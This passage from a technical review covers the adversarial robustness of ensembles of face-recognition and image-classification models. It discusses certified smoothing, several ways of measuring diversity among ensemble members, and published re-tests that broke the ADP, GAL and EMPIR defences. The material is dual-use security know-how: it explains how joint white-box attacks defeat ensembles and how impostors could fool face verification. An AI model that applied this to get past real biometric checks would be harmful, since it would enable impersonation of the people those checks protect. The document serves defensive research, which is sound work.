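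A certificate for verification follows directly, because the score against a fixed enrolled embedding of length one cannot change faster than the login embedding does. For an impostor whose score is 0, the ArcFace threshold of 0.284 and $\sigma=0.25$ give a certified radius of $0.284\times0.25/0.8\approx0.09$. Spread evenly over a face crop, that changes each pixel value by about a tenth of one step on the scale of 255. A real system would have to reset its threshold for averaged embeddings, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. The theorem's limit on how fast a score can change does not depend on how the members' gradients align, so it is the same for the average of several members as for one. An ensemble would therefore improve the certificate only if it put impostors' scores further below the threshold.

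Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, bounded the angle directly. Let $\hat S$ be the average of $(1+\cos)/2$ between the embeddings of noisy copies and that of the clean image. After a change of size at most $\epsilon$, the smoothed embedding's cosine with the clean embedding is at least

$$\gamma=2\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\epsilon/\sigma\bigr)-1 ,$$

provided that $\gamma$ is positive. They tested CLIP and two similar general-purpose image encoders and counted an image as protected if $\gamma$ exceeded 0.5. For CLIP with $\sigma=0.25$, the average certified radius was 0.118, or 0.267 after they added trained noise-removal modules.

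That criterion is too lenient for faces. A cosine of 0.5 lets the embedding turn by 60 degrees, which could move an impostor from 90 degrees away from the victim to 30 degrees, well within the ArcFace threshold of about 73 degrees. To keep this impostor out, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 0.96, which would shrink the certified radius. However, the certificates are conservative. With the modules and $\sigma=0.5$, Xia and colleagues certified only 0.8% of images for CLIP at a radius of 0.75, but 98% kept a cosine above 0.5 under their stronger attack at a radius of 2.

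Face identification is more like image retrieval than classification, since it also looks for the nearest stored embedding. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) uses a smoothed embedding to certify the nearest match. Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2025) argue that attacks on retrieval have different goals from attacks on classification and that classifiers' certificates do not carry over directly. In *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, they develop certificates for retrieval using a new definition of robustness.

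The obstacle is smaller for verification against one enrolled image. The system can give only two answers, so one can treat the extractors, the combining rule and the threshold as a single base classifier and smooth its decision. The formula $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A)$ then applies to any ensemble and any rule in the earlier table. This requires running every member on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies at each login, with extractors that still recognise faces despite the noise.

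It is uncertain whether they would. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to individual face recognition models to certify them against changes in a face's visible attributes rather than its pixels. The models had resisted the attacks fairly well, but their certified accuracy within the range of changes that preserve identity was "remarkably low". A missing guarantee does not prove that a successful attack exists, so the paper goes too far in concluding that stronger attacks can fool these models. None of these works certifies an ensemble of face extractors, and no such certificate appears to have been published.

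## How diversity among members is measured

Researchers use the word "diversity" for several quantities, including the two in the mathematical analysis, the cosine between the members' gradients and the variance of their outputs. An ensemble can score high on one measure and low on another. Some measures need only ordinary photographs, while others require running attacks. Measures based on attacks are more informative about robustness, but they take more computation, and their reliability depends on how good the attack is.

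### Disagreement on unaltered images

The oldest measures compare which inputs the members get wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten of them. For two members and $N$ test inputs, let $N^{00}$ be the number of inputs that both get wrong, and $N^{01}$ and $N^{10}$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets wrong. The disagreement and the double fault are

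$$\mathrm{Dis}=\frac{N^{01}+N^{10}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{DF}=\frac{N^{00}}{N},$$

and for a larger ensemble one averages them over all pairs of members.

Suppose two extractors each err on 30 of 10,000 face comparisons, and 20 of those errors coincide. Both then err on 0.2% of comparisons (the double fault), and exactly one errs on another 0.2% (the disagreement). Even if no errors coincided, the disagreement would be only 0.6%. Highly accurate extractors therefore cannot have high disagreement, and their score depends on a few dozen difficult comparisons.

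Disagreement also doesn't depend on which member is right. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate this with their entropy measure, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the members' verdicts split as evenly as possible. If two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, the entropy is 1 and the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a second bad one leaves the entropy at 1 but makes the vote always wrong. The average disagreement also stays at two-thirds, while the double fault rises from 0 to one-third.

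The same paper tested whether the measures predict the accuracy of real ensembles. In six set-ups with nine classifiers each, the average rank correlation between diversity and accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.30, although the measures mostly agreed with one another. The double fault predicted accuracy better than most, with a correlation of −0.95 with majority-vote accuracy in one set-up, but it counts errors and so partly measures accuracy itself.

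Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain part of the difficulty. The previous section's identity for squared error, in which diversity is subtracted from the members' average error, has counterparts for several other losses, provided that the combining rule suits the loss. In each case

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}.$$

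Bias is the error that remains after averaging over possible training sets, and variance is the error that comes from the choice of training set. The diversity term measures how much the members disagree and does not depend on the correct answer. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should balance the three terms instead of maximising diversity. However, no such formula holds for a loss that only counts right and wrong decisions. The effect of disagreement then depends on the correct answers, as in the example of the three classifiers. This applies to face verification because a login decision is either right or wrong.

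Another problem is that all these statistics describe ordinary inputs. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that the classical measures assume inputs drawn independently from one distribution, whereas an attacker chooses them. Two extractors could agree on all 10,000 comparisons and still fail on different altered images, or make different errors on ordinary photographs and still fail under the same attack.

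### The determinant and the rotated copy

Another approach compares vectors instead of verdicts. Assign each member $i$ a vector $v_i$ of length one, and put the inner products $v_i\cdot v_j$ into a matrix $G$. The determinant of $G$ is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if one of them is a combination of the others. For three vectors with a common cosine $c$,

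$$\det G=1+2c^3-3c^2 ,$$

which is 1 at $c=0$, 0.5 at $c=0.5$ and 0.028 at $c=0.9$. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) uses a determinant of this kind in ADP, a method for training ensembles of classifiers, where the vectors come from each member's predictions for the wrong classes.

The determinant detects redundancy that pairwise comparisons can miss. Three unit vectors in one plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, have pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These average only 0.17, but the determinant is 0 because the middle vector is the sum of the other two.

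The determinant's scale depends on the number of members. For $K$ vectors with a common cosine $c$, it equals $(1-c)^{K-1}(1+(K-1)c)$, so at $c=0.5$ it falls from 0.5 for three members to 0.035 for eight. It also penalises opposed vectors. For three gradients with a common cosine of −0.5, the determinant is 0, even though these gradients cancel and the linear model gives an infinite gain.

The more serious problem is the choice of vectors. A deployed face system has no class probabilities, and the members' embeddings of the same photograph are poor substitutes because, as noted earlier, the angular-margin loss does not fix the direction of an embedding.

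If extractor B is an exact copy of extractor A, both output the same embedding for every photograph, so the determinant is 0. B's embeddings and class vectors can then all be rotated by splitting the coordinates into pairs and replacing each pair $(a,b)$ with $(-b,a)$. The inner product of any embedding with its rotated version is a sum of terms $-ab+ab$, which is 0, so the determinant rises from 0 to 1 for every photograph.

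B still makes the same decisions as A. Suppose A places the enrolled image at (1, 0) and the login photograph at (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. B places them at (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which also gives 0.6. Because a rotation preserves all angles, B's score has the same gradient with respect to the pixels as A's, and every adversarial example that fools A fools B by the same margin. Averaging their embeddings does not help either, since it gives (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.7), whose cosine similarity is again 0.6.

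Three identical extractors can also reach the maximum if two of them have their output coordinates reordered and some signs flipped. The first extractor's embedding stays the same, while each block of four coordinates $(a,b,c,d)$ becomes $(-b,a,-d,c)$ in the second and $(-c,d,a,-b)$ in the third. The three embeddings are then perpendicular to one another for every photograph.

More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that one can transform a layer's activations and undo the transformation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's output. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) warns that even linearly independent feature vectors may be permutations of one another, and measures diversity on output probabilities instead.

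Training that rewards a high determinant between embeddings could therefore succeed by rotating the members' embeddings, without making their weaknesses any different. A method that works on embeddings, such as feature diversity promotion, needs to rule this out. Sharing one set of class vectors among the members would do so, because any rotation would move some of those tens of thousands of varied vectors. An exact rotated copy is an extreme case, but comparisons of separately trained face extractors, covered later, suggest that real extractors are fairly close to being rotated copies of each other.

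### Similarity of representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem by comparing relations between images instead of directions. One runs the same $n$ images through both models and subtracts each model's average embedding. For each model separately, one then computes the inner products between all pairs of images. CKA measures how well the two resulting tables match. In the linear version that Kornblith and colleagues mostly use,

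$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ contain one centred embedding per row and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tables are identical up to scale, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's embeddings changes nothing, so A and its rotated copy correctly score 1.

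Some older indexes are also unchanged by every other invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such an index gives the same result for all representations with at least as many dimensions as there are test images, provided the images' vectors are linearly independent. Under that condition, using such an index to compare 512-dimensional embeddings on 500 photographs would be meaningless.

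Another weakness of CKA is that a high value for two face extractors on ordinary photographs may mean only that both recognise people well. If two ideal extractors each map all photographs of one person to a single point and place different people at right angles, their similarity tables are identical and their CKA is exactly 1, even when one relies on the eyes and the other on the jaw. The task constrains the hidden layers less, but their CKA still describes only the chosen images, not what happens when an attacker alters them.

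Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this connection on a large collection of standard image classifiers. The similarity scores, based on CKA between layers, all lay between 0.32 and 0.57, with a mean of 0.45. A decision tree predicted the success of transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy for the black-box attacks and one white-box method. But the results varied across subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel are cautious about generalising them. Complex networks such as DenseNet had low similarity to the others, yet complex networks were also more vulnerable to some transferred attacks, which is the opposite of what one would expect if low similarity protected a model.

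Researchers still use CKA for this purpose. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses it to compare networks. *AnchorRep* (2026) trains language models to lower their CKA with another model on harmful prompts, based on the hypothesis that attacks transfer because of shared geometry.

### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment compares how the members respond to changes in the image. If $D_i$ is the distance that member $i$ computes between the login photograph $x$ and the enrolled image, the alignment of two members is

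$$r_{ij}(x)=\frac{\nabla_x D_i\cdot\nabla_x D_j}{\lVert\nabla_x D_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x D_j\rVert_2}.$$

This is the cosine $r$ of the linear model. It equals 1 for the rotated copy, because the rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses gradient alignment as a proxy for the dimensionality of the set of image changes that fool all the members at once. Existing ways of estimating that dimensionality were too slow to use during training or involved functions with no usable gradient. The cosine similarity between the members' gradients takes little compute and is easy to minimise.

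The linear analysis showed that the cosine does not determine the gain under a per-pixel budget and can change a short distance from the original photograph. The cosine also ignores the gradients' lengths. Suppose two members have perpendicular gradients, one of length 10 and the other of length 1. The mean gradient lies within 6 degrees of the longer one. Although the cosine is 0, an attacker who ignores the less sensitive member moves the average score almost as far as one who attacks both. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains members with one penalty for the gradients' directions and another for their lengths.

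Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, worked out what else matters when an ensemble averages its outputs. If a member $f_j$ is linear within a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, its worst squared error there is

$$\bigl(|f_j-y|+\epsilon\lVert\nabla f_j\rVert_2\bigr)^2,$$

where $y$ is the correct output. Expanding the square gives one term for the error on the unaltered image, one for the gradient and one for their product. Averaging the members reduces each of the three, so

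$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average member loss}-\text{prediction diversity}-\text{gradient diversity}-\text{cross diversity}.$$

Prediction diversity is the variance of the members' outputs on the unaltered image. Gradient diversity is $\epsilon^2$ times the variance of their gradients, which depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angles between them. Cross diversity is the reduction in the product term.

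Guo and colleagues give an example of two ensembles, each with two linear members. In both, the members' gradients have a cosine of −0.45 and the members' average loss under attack is 24. But the loss of the ensemble itself is 8 in the first case and about 7.2 in the second. Gradient diversity accounts for the whole reduction of 16 in the first ensemble. In the second, it contributes 15.8, and cross diversity adds another 1.0. A measure based only on the cosine could not detect this small difference.

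Their experiment is less convincing. They trained ensembles of up to 12 small networks on two classes of CIFAR-10 and found that the loss under attack kept falling as they added members, while the average cosine stayed almost constant. They take this as evidence that the cosine is not enough, but the linear model also predicts the falling loss, since at a fixed cosine its gain grows with the number of members.

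Diversity is much harder to compute without the linear approximation. Guo and colleagues define the exact diversity as the members' average worst loss within the budget minus the ensemble's worst loss. They prove computing it is NP-hard even for two networks of a common type, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, one has to approximate it, either with gradients or by running attacks.

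### The transfer matrix

The most direct way to compare members is to attack each one and test the resulting adversarial examples on the others. In a transfer matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of adversarial examples made against member $i$ that fool member $j$. The diagonal contains the white-box success rates.

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports such matrices for ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, computed on 1,000 images that all three classified correctly. In an ensemble trained for low gradient alignment, more than 80% of the adversarial examples transferred between two of the members. Between members trained with ADP, 60% to 70% transferred. DVERGE, which trains each member on images crafted against the others, reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. Low gradient alignment during training evidently does not guarantee low transfer. The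 first result is also a reason to publish the whole matrix, because an average over all pairs would partly hide the high transfer between those two members.

These transfer rates count any wrong label as a success. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* points out that transfer is mainly dangerous when both models make the same mistake, because a defender could otherwise use their disagreement to detect the attack. This caveat does not apply to face verification, because two members that wrongly accept an impostor always make the same mistake.

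A more important limitation is that every row describes an attack on a single member. An invented example shows how misleading that can be. Three extractors A, B and C follow the linear model. The cosine between A's and B's gradients is 0.5, and C's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the others. The three members have the same margin on any one photograph, and the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across 100 impostor photographs. The attacker has a Euclidean budget of 1.

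An attack along A's gradient raises A's score by 1, B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.1. It therefore fools A on all the photographs, B on half of them and C on a tenth. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Attack made against | Fools A | Fools B | Fools C | Fools all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| All three at once | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

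The transfer matrix, which is the first three rows of this table without the last column, understates the risk from an attacker who knows all three members. Such an attacker can choose a direction that raises every score by 0.69. If all members must accept, this attack succeeds on 69% of the photographs, compared with the 10% one would expect from the matrix. Attacking only A and B raises both scores by 0.87, so a majority vote would fail on 87%.

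The matrix understates the danger because an attack on one member uses the entire budget on that member, and any effect on the others is incidental. A joint attack gives up some of the effect on A that it doesn't need, so that it can also fool B and C. The understatement is greatest when the members' gradients are perpendicular. The transfer rates between members are then zero, but a joint attack on three members still raises every score by 0.58 and fools all three on 58% of the photographs.

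DVERGE seems to show that an ensemble can have low transfer rates between its members and still be vulnerable to white-box attacks. Its transfer rates are 3% to 6%, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its robustness against white-box attacks remains quite low. A transfer matrix is good evidence only about an attacker who has access to just one of the members.

### The number of attacks needed to defeat a pool

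Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, ask how many different adversarial examples an attacker needs to defeat most of a pool of $M$ models. For an altered image $x'$ within the budget, let $C(x')$ be the set of models that it fools. The systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) at coverage $1-\delta$ is

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac1M\min\Bigl\{|V| : \Bigl|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Bigr|\ge(1-\delta)M\Bigr\}.$$

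SAR is the size of the smallest set $V$ of altered images, all made from the same original, that together fool at least a share $1-\delta$ of the models, divided by the number of models $M$. If one altered image is enough, SAR is $1/M$. If no set fools enough models, SAR is defined as 1.

In the invented example, one joint attack defeats all three members on any photograph with a margin below 0.69. Between 0.69 and 0.87, the attacker needs two images, one for A and B and another for C. Above 0.87, the attacker needs a separate image for each member. SAR at full coverage is therefore 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in these three cases, respectively, and averages 0.48 across the photographs.

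Finding the smallest set exactly is again NP-hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily. They first attack all the models jointly, crafting one image to raise the models' average loss, and remove every model that it fools. They repeat this with the remaining models until they reach the required coverage. If a joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone, and set that model aside if this fails too.

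The estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack or a better choice of images might defeat the models with fewer images. If each joint attack fools at least a fraction $\alpha$ as many of the remaining models as the best possible image would, the estimate is at most $1+\ln(\tau)/\alpha$ times the true value, where $\tau$ is the number of models to defeat. For 17 models and perfect attacks ($\alpha=1$), that factor is 3.8. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ in practice, so a small difference between two pools may reflect the attack rather than the models.

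SAR was designed for a population of models that are used separately, such as the extractors of twenty different banks. An ensemble makes one decision about one image, so an attacker has to fool enough members with that image alone. The number of images needed to fool the members separately doesn't matter. The relevant part of SAR is how often a single image fools as many members as the combining rule requires, which is the success rate of a joint attack.

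The definition also mixes diversity with individual robustness. Twenty identical models have a SAR of 1, the highest possible value, if no attack can fool them, and a SAR of 0.05 if an attack can. One therefore has to read SAR alongside the individual attack success rates.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 classifiers:

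| Pool | Networks | What differs between the models | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | one hidden layer of 256 units | random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | one hidden layer of 256 units | also the training regime, including resampled and distorted data | 98.3% |
| High diversity | 16 convolutional networks of several designs, 4 with one hidden layer | also the architecture | 99.2% |

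With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the high-diversity pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained higher with larger changes. This fits the idea that different architectures have different weaknesses. But the high-diversity pool is also the only one with convolutional networks, and if these are harder to fool individually, that alone could raise its SAR.

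The second experiment avoids this confusion by following one pool over time. The researchers used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. The teacher, a larger network with 99.5% accuracy, labelled 240,000 further images of digits. The researchers trained all 20 models of the high-diversity pool on these labels and measured SAR on 1,000 test images during training. The number of distinct attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on each model hardly changed.

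The shared teacher is the likely cause, but training the students on the same 240,000 images may also have contributed. Separating the two effects would require training a second pool on those images with labels from different teachers.

Language models showed a similar but less clear pattern. In a pool of eight, the average number of distinct attacks needed to defeat every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. In a pool of ten smaller models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, but individual robustness also fell by 5.3%, so some of the decline came from weaker individual models.

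If the MNIST result carries over to faces, three extractors distilled from the same large model could share many weaknesses even if their architectures differ. Testing each extractor separately would not reveal this, but a joint attack could.

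## Experiments with ensembles of image classifiers and detectors

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups trained ensembles of image classifiers to have different weaknesses, and other groups attacked these ensembles with stronger methods. Most experiments used CIFAR-10 and ensembles of two to eight small networks. The usual measure is accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the ensemble still classifies correctly. Attack budgets in this section are limits on the change to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, so budgets of 0.01 and 0.031 are about 2.6 and 8 steps out of 255.

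### Spreading out the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, by Pang, Xu and colleagues, addresses a problem with older measures of diversity, which reward ensemble members for making different errors. Modern networks make few errors, so rewarding different ones would reduce accuracy. ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) therefore lets every member favour the correct class and makes the members differ only in how they distribute the remaining probability among the wrong classes. If each member gives a different wrong class the second-highest probability, an image that pushes one member into an error is less likely to push the others into the same error.

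For a training image of class $y$, ADP minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log F^k_y\;-\;\alpha\,\mathcal H(\mathcal F)\;-\;\beta\log\det\bigl(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\bigr).$$

$F^k_y$ is the probability that member $k$ assigns to the correct class. $\mathcal F$ is the average of the members' predictions, and $\mathcal H$ is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the classes. Each column of $\tilde M$ contains one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length one. The determinant is the one described in the previous section.

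The determinant has no effect without the entropy term. It depends only on the angles between the rescaled vectors, so the first term can still drive the probability of the correct class to 1. Pang and colleagues proved that this is the optimum when $\alpha=0$, as in ordinary training. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes, and the determinant then divides those classes among the members. For ten classes, three members and $\alpha=2$, their formula gives an optimal probability of about 59% for the correct class. Each member spreads the other 41% over three wrong classes of its own, at about 14% each. These classes can change from image to image, so a member might put this probability on car, frog and ship for one picture of a dog, and on plane, truck and cat for another.

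The experiments used ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks, a small standard design. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ADP made each member slightly less accurate but lowered the ensemble's error rate from 6.8% to 6.6%. Under a 10-step iterated attack with a budget of 0.01, it raised the ensemble's accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. The entropy term alone raised it to 43.2%, so about four-fifths of the gain did not require the determinant term. Even with the entropy term alone, the members were more diverse than usual, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of less confident predictions.

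The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to training being numerically harder when each of the 99 wrong classes receives a tiny probability. Face extractors train on tens of thousands of identities, so this problem could be much worse for them.

### Re-testing ADP

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that anyone who proposes a defence should also attempt an adaptive attack on it. They suggest running many attacks and judging each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each leave 40% of images correctly classified, but only 20% are correctly classified under both, the accuracy to report is 20%.

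Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen published defences, three of them ensembles, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. For ADP they used the released code and trained networks, kept the budget at 0.01, and strengthened the attack step by step:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy of ADP |
|---|---|
| Original attack: 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48% |
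| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The B&B attack, named after Brendel and Bethge, starts with a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies. It then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

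Nothing in this sequence exploits a special property of ADP. The biggest drop came from the step size, probably because the original steps were too small to use the full budget from a random starting point. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget can move a pixel value by at most 0.01, but a pixel that starts 0.005 below its original value might need to end 0.01 above it, a distance of 0.015. Even if every step went in the right direction, the pixels would on average use only three-quarters of the budget. This may also explain an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the original results, where the same attack left 46.6% accuracy when it started from the unaltered image and 48.4% when it started from a random point.

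They found it equally suspicious that ADP seemed more robust than adversarial training, at 30.4% against 27.8% with a budget of 0.02. However, these two figures come from different attacks. ADP was more robust when the attack started from the unaltered image (31.0% against 27.8%), but less robust when the start was random (30.4% against 32.8%). It was still surprising that an ensemble could come so close to adversarial training without training on adversarial examples.

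Averaging probabilities can also make an ensemble look more robust than it is under a short attack, through an effect that a single network cannot have. Consider three members, two classes, and an attack that raises the loss $-\log$ of the average probability of the correct class. If a member gives that class probability $p$, its influence on the direction of the attack is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Suppose two members give the correct class 99% and the third gives it 50%. Their influences are 0.0099, 0.0099 and 0.25, so the attack mostly follows the third member. When that member's probability has fallen to 1%, the average is still 66% and the ensemble is still right. The attack concentrates on the two confident members only after that, and if it runs out of steps first, the ensemble looks robust.

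Two other groups confirmed the weakness of ADP. Yang and colleagues, who developed DVERGE, trained their own three-member ADP ensembles and attacked them with 50 larger steps from five starting points. Accuracy was 9.3% with a budget of 0.01 and 0.4% with a budget of 0.02, compared with the 48.4% and 30.4% that Pang and colleagues had reported. An eight-member ADP ensemble classified 4.9% of images correctly under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.02, but only 0.4% under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that ADP obscures its gradients.

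Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, attacked defences without using their gradients. Their attacker submits images to the defence, trains a substitute network on the answers, and crafts adversarial examples on the substitute. They varied how much of the original training data the attacker had, from 1% to 100%. ADP did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Mahmood et al. had no adequate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result.

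Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, objected to the B&B attack in Tramèr and colleagues' re-test. Its starting images were altered by up to 0.15 and had already reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so in their view B&B itself contributed very little. But a starting image outside the 0.01 budget does not count as a success, so B&B still has to shrink the change to that size. The ordinary gradient attack had also already reduced accuracy to 7%.

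### Two ensembles with other kinds of diversity

Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested a 2019 defence by Verma and Swami, which assigns each class a binary code and trains each ensemble member to predict one digit of it. Because the members learn different tasks, attacks should transfer less easily between them. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

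They also reported nearly 40% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which cannot be due to robustness. A change of 0.5 per pixel value is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier cannot be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a series of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations and used a different loss, which brought accuracy below 20% with a budget of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts per label, reduced it to below 5%.

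EMPIR, the third ensemble, takes a majority vote among one ordinary network and two networks that store their weights and activations at low precision. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy with a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities and attacked the average for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a budget of 0.031. The attack worked even though the average approximates a majority vote poorly, since an attacker needs to fool only two of the three members.

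These re-tests refute the published accuracies, but they don't show that diversity is useless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness.

### Training for misaligned gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, aimed at a narrower target, an attacker who crafts images on a surrogate. They wanted to minimise the highest cosine between any two members' gradients. Because the maximum is not smooth, which slows training, they used a smooth substitute and minimised

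$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\lambda\,\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\bigl(\cos(\nabla_xJ_a,\nabla_xJ_b)\bigr),$$

where $J_i$ is member $i$'s ordinary loss and $\lambda=0.5$. The second term is the gradient alignment loss, or GAL. They also had to replace the networks' usual activation function, ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. It produced gradients with so many zeros that training could not adjust the angles between them.

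GAL is a smooth but loose substitute for the largest pairwise cosine. For three members, it is 1.40 both when all three pairwise cosines are 0.3 and when one is 0.9 and the other two are −0.22. Training can therefore lower GAL by pushing one member away from the other two, even if those two stay closely aligned. This may explain the high transfer rate, mentioned earlier, between two of the three members in Yang and colleagues' GAL ensemble.

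Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the architecture and the training data and used another five-member ensemble as the surrogate. The table gives accuracy under the most effective of five attacks with a budget of 0.03.

| Training of five ResNet-20 networks | Unaltered images | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% |
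| Training on another network's adversarial examples | 87.9% | 65.9% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% |

GAL helps, but on its own it protected less than training on adversarial examples made against a separate network, and it reduced accuracy more. With a perturbation budget of 0.09, the GAL ensemble's accuracy fell to 11.7%.

In the same study, an ordinary ensemble of five networks with four different architectures had an accuracy of 10.6% under the transfer attack, compared with 8.6% for five networks with the same architecture. The surrogate used the same mix of architectures, so varying them gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew which ones the defender had chosen.

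Kariyappa and Qureshi did not claim that GAL protects against white-box attacks, and Yang and colleagues found that it gave very little protection. Under these attacks, three-member GAL ensembles had an accuracy of 9.3% with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and 0.3% with 0.02. This agrees with the earlier *TRS* experiment on an ensemble trained only for low cosine similarity.

### Training on the other members' weaknesses

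DVERGE works with the adversarial examples themselves instead of a proxy such as the cosine. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a cat, $x_s$, and one of a ship, $x$. DVERGE alters the cat slightly until a hidden layer $l$ of member $A$ responds almost as it does to the ship:

$$x'=\underset{z:\,\lVert z-x_s\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\;\bigl\lVert f_A^{\,l}(z)-f_A^{\,l}(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2 .$$

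The altered image still looks like a cat to a person, but $A$ tends to classify it as a ship. The other members then train to label it as a cat. Each member serves as $A$ in turn, and training picks a new hidden layer at random in each pass through the data. This objective has the same form as impersonation in face recognition.

Each DVERGE member trains only on attacks against the other members, not on attacks against itself as in adversarial training, so it can keep weaknesses that the others do not share. Yang and colleagues chose this approach because they believe that networks get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by removing these patterns, so DVERGE distributes them among the members instead.

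For their transfer test, they crafted 30 adversarial versions of each image on ordinary surrogate ensembles and counted the image as correctly classified only if the defence got all 30 right. They repeated the test with surrogates trained by the same method as the defence. The table shows the results for three-member ensembles as percentages, with the budgets in brackets.

| Training | Unaltered | Transfer (0.03) | Transfer, same training method (0.03) | White-box (0.01) | White-box (0.03) |
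|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0 | not reported | 1.1 | 0 |
| ADP | 92.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| GAL | 88.3 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | not reported | 69.1 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | not reported | 71.4 | 44.1 |

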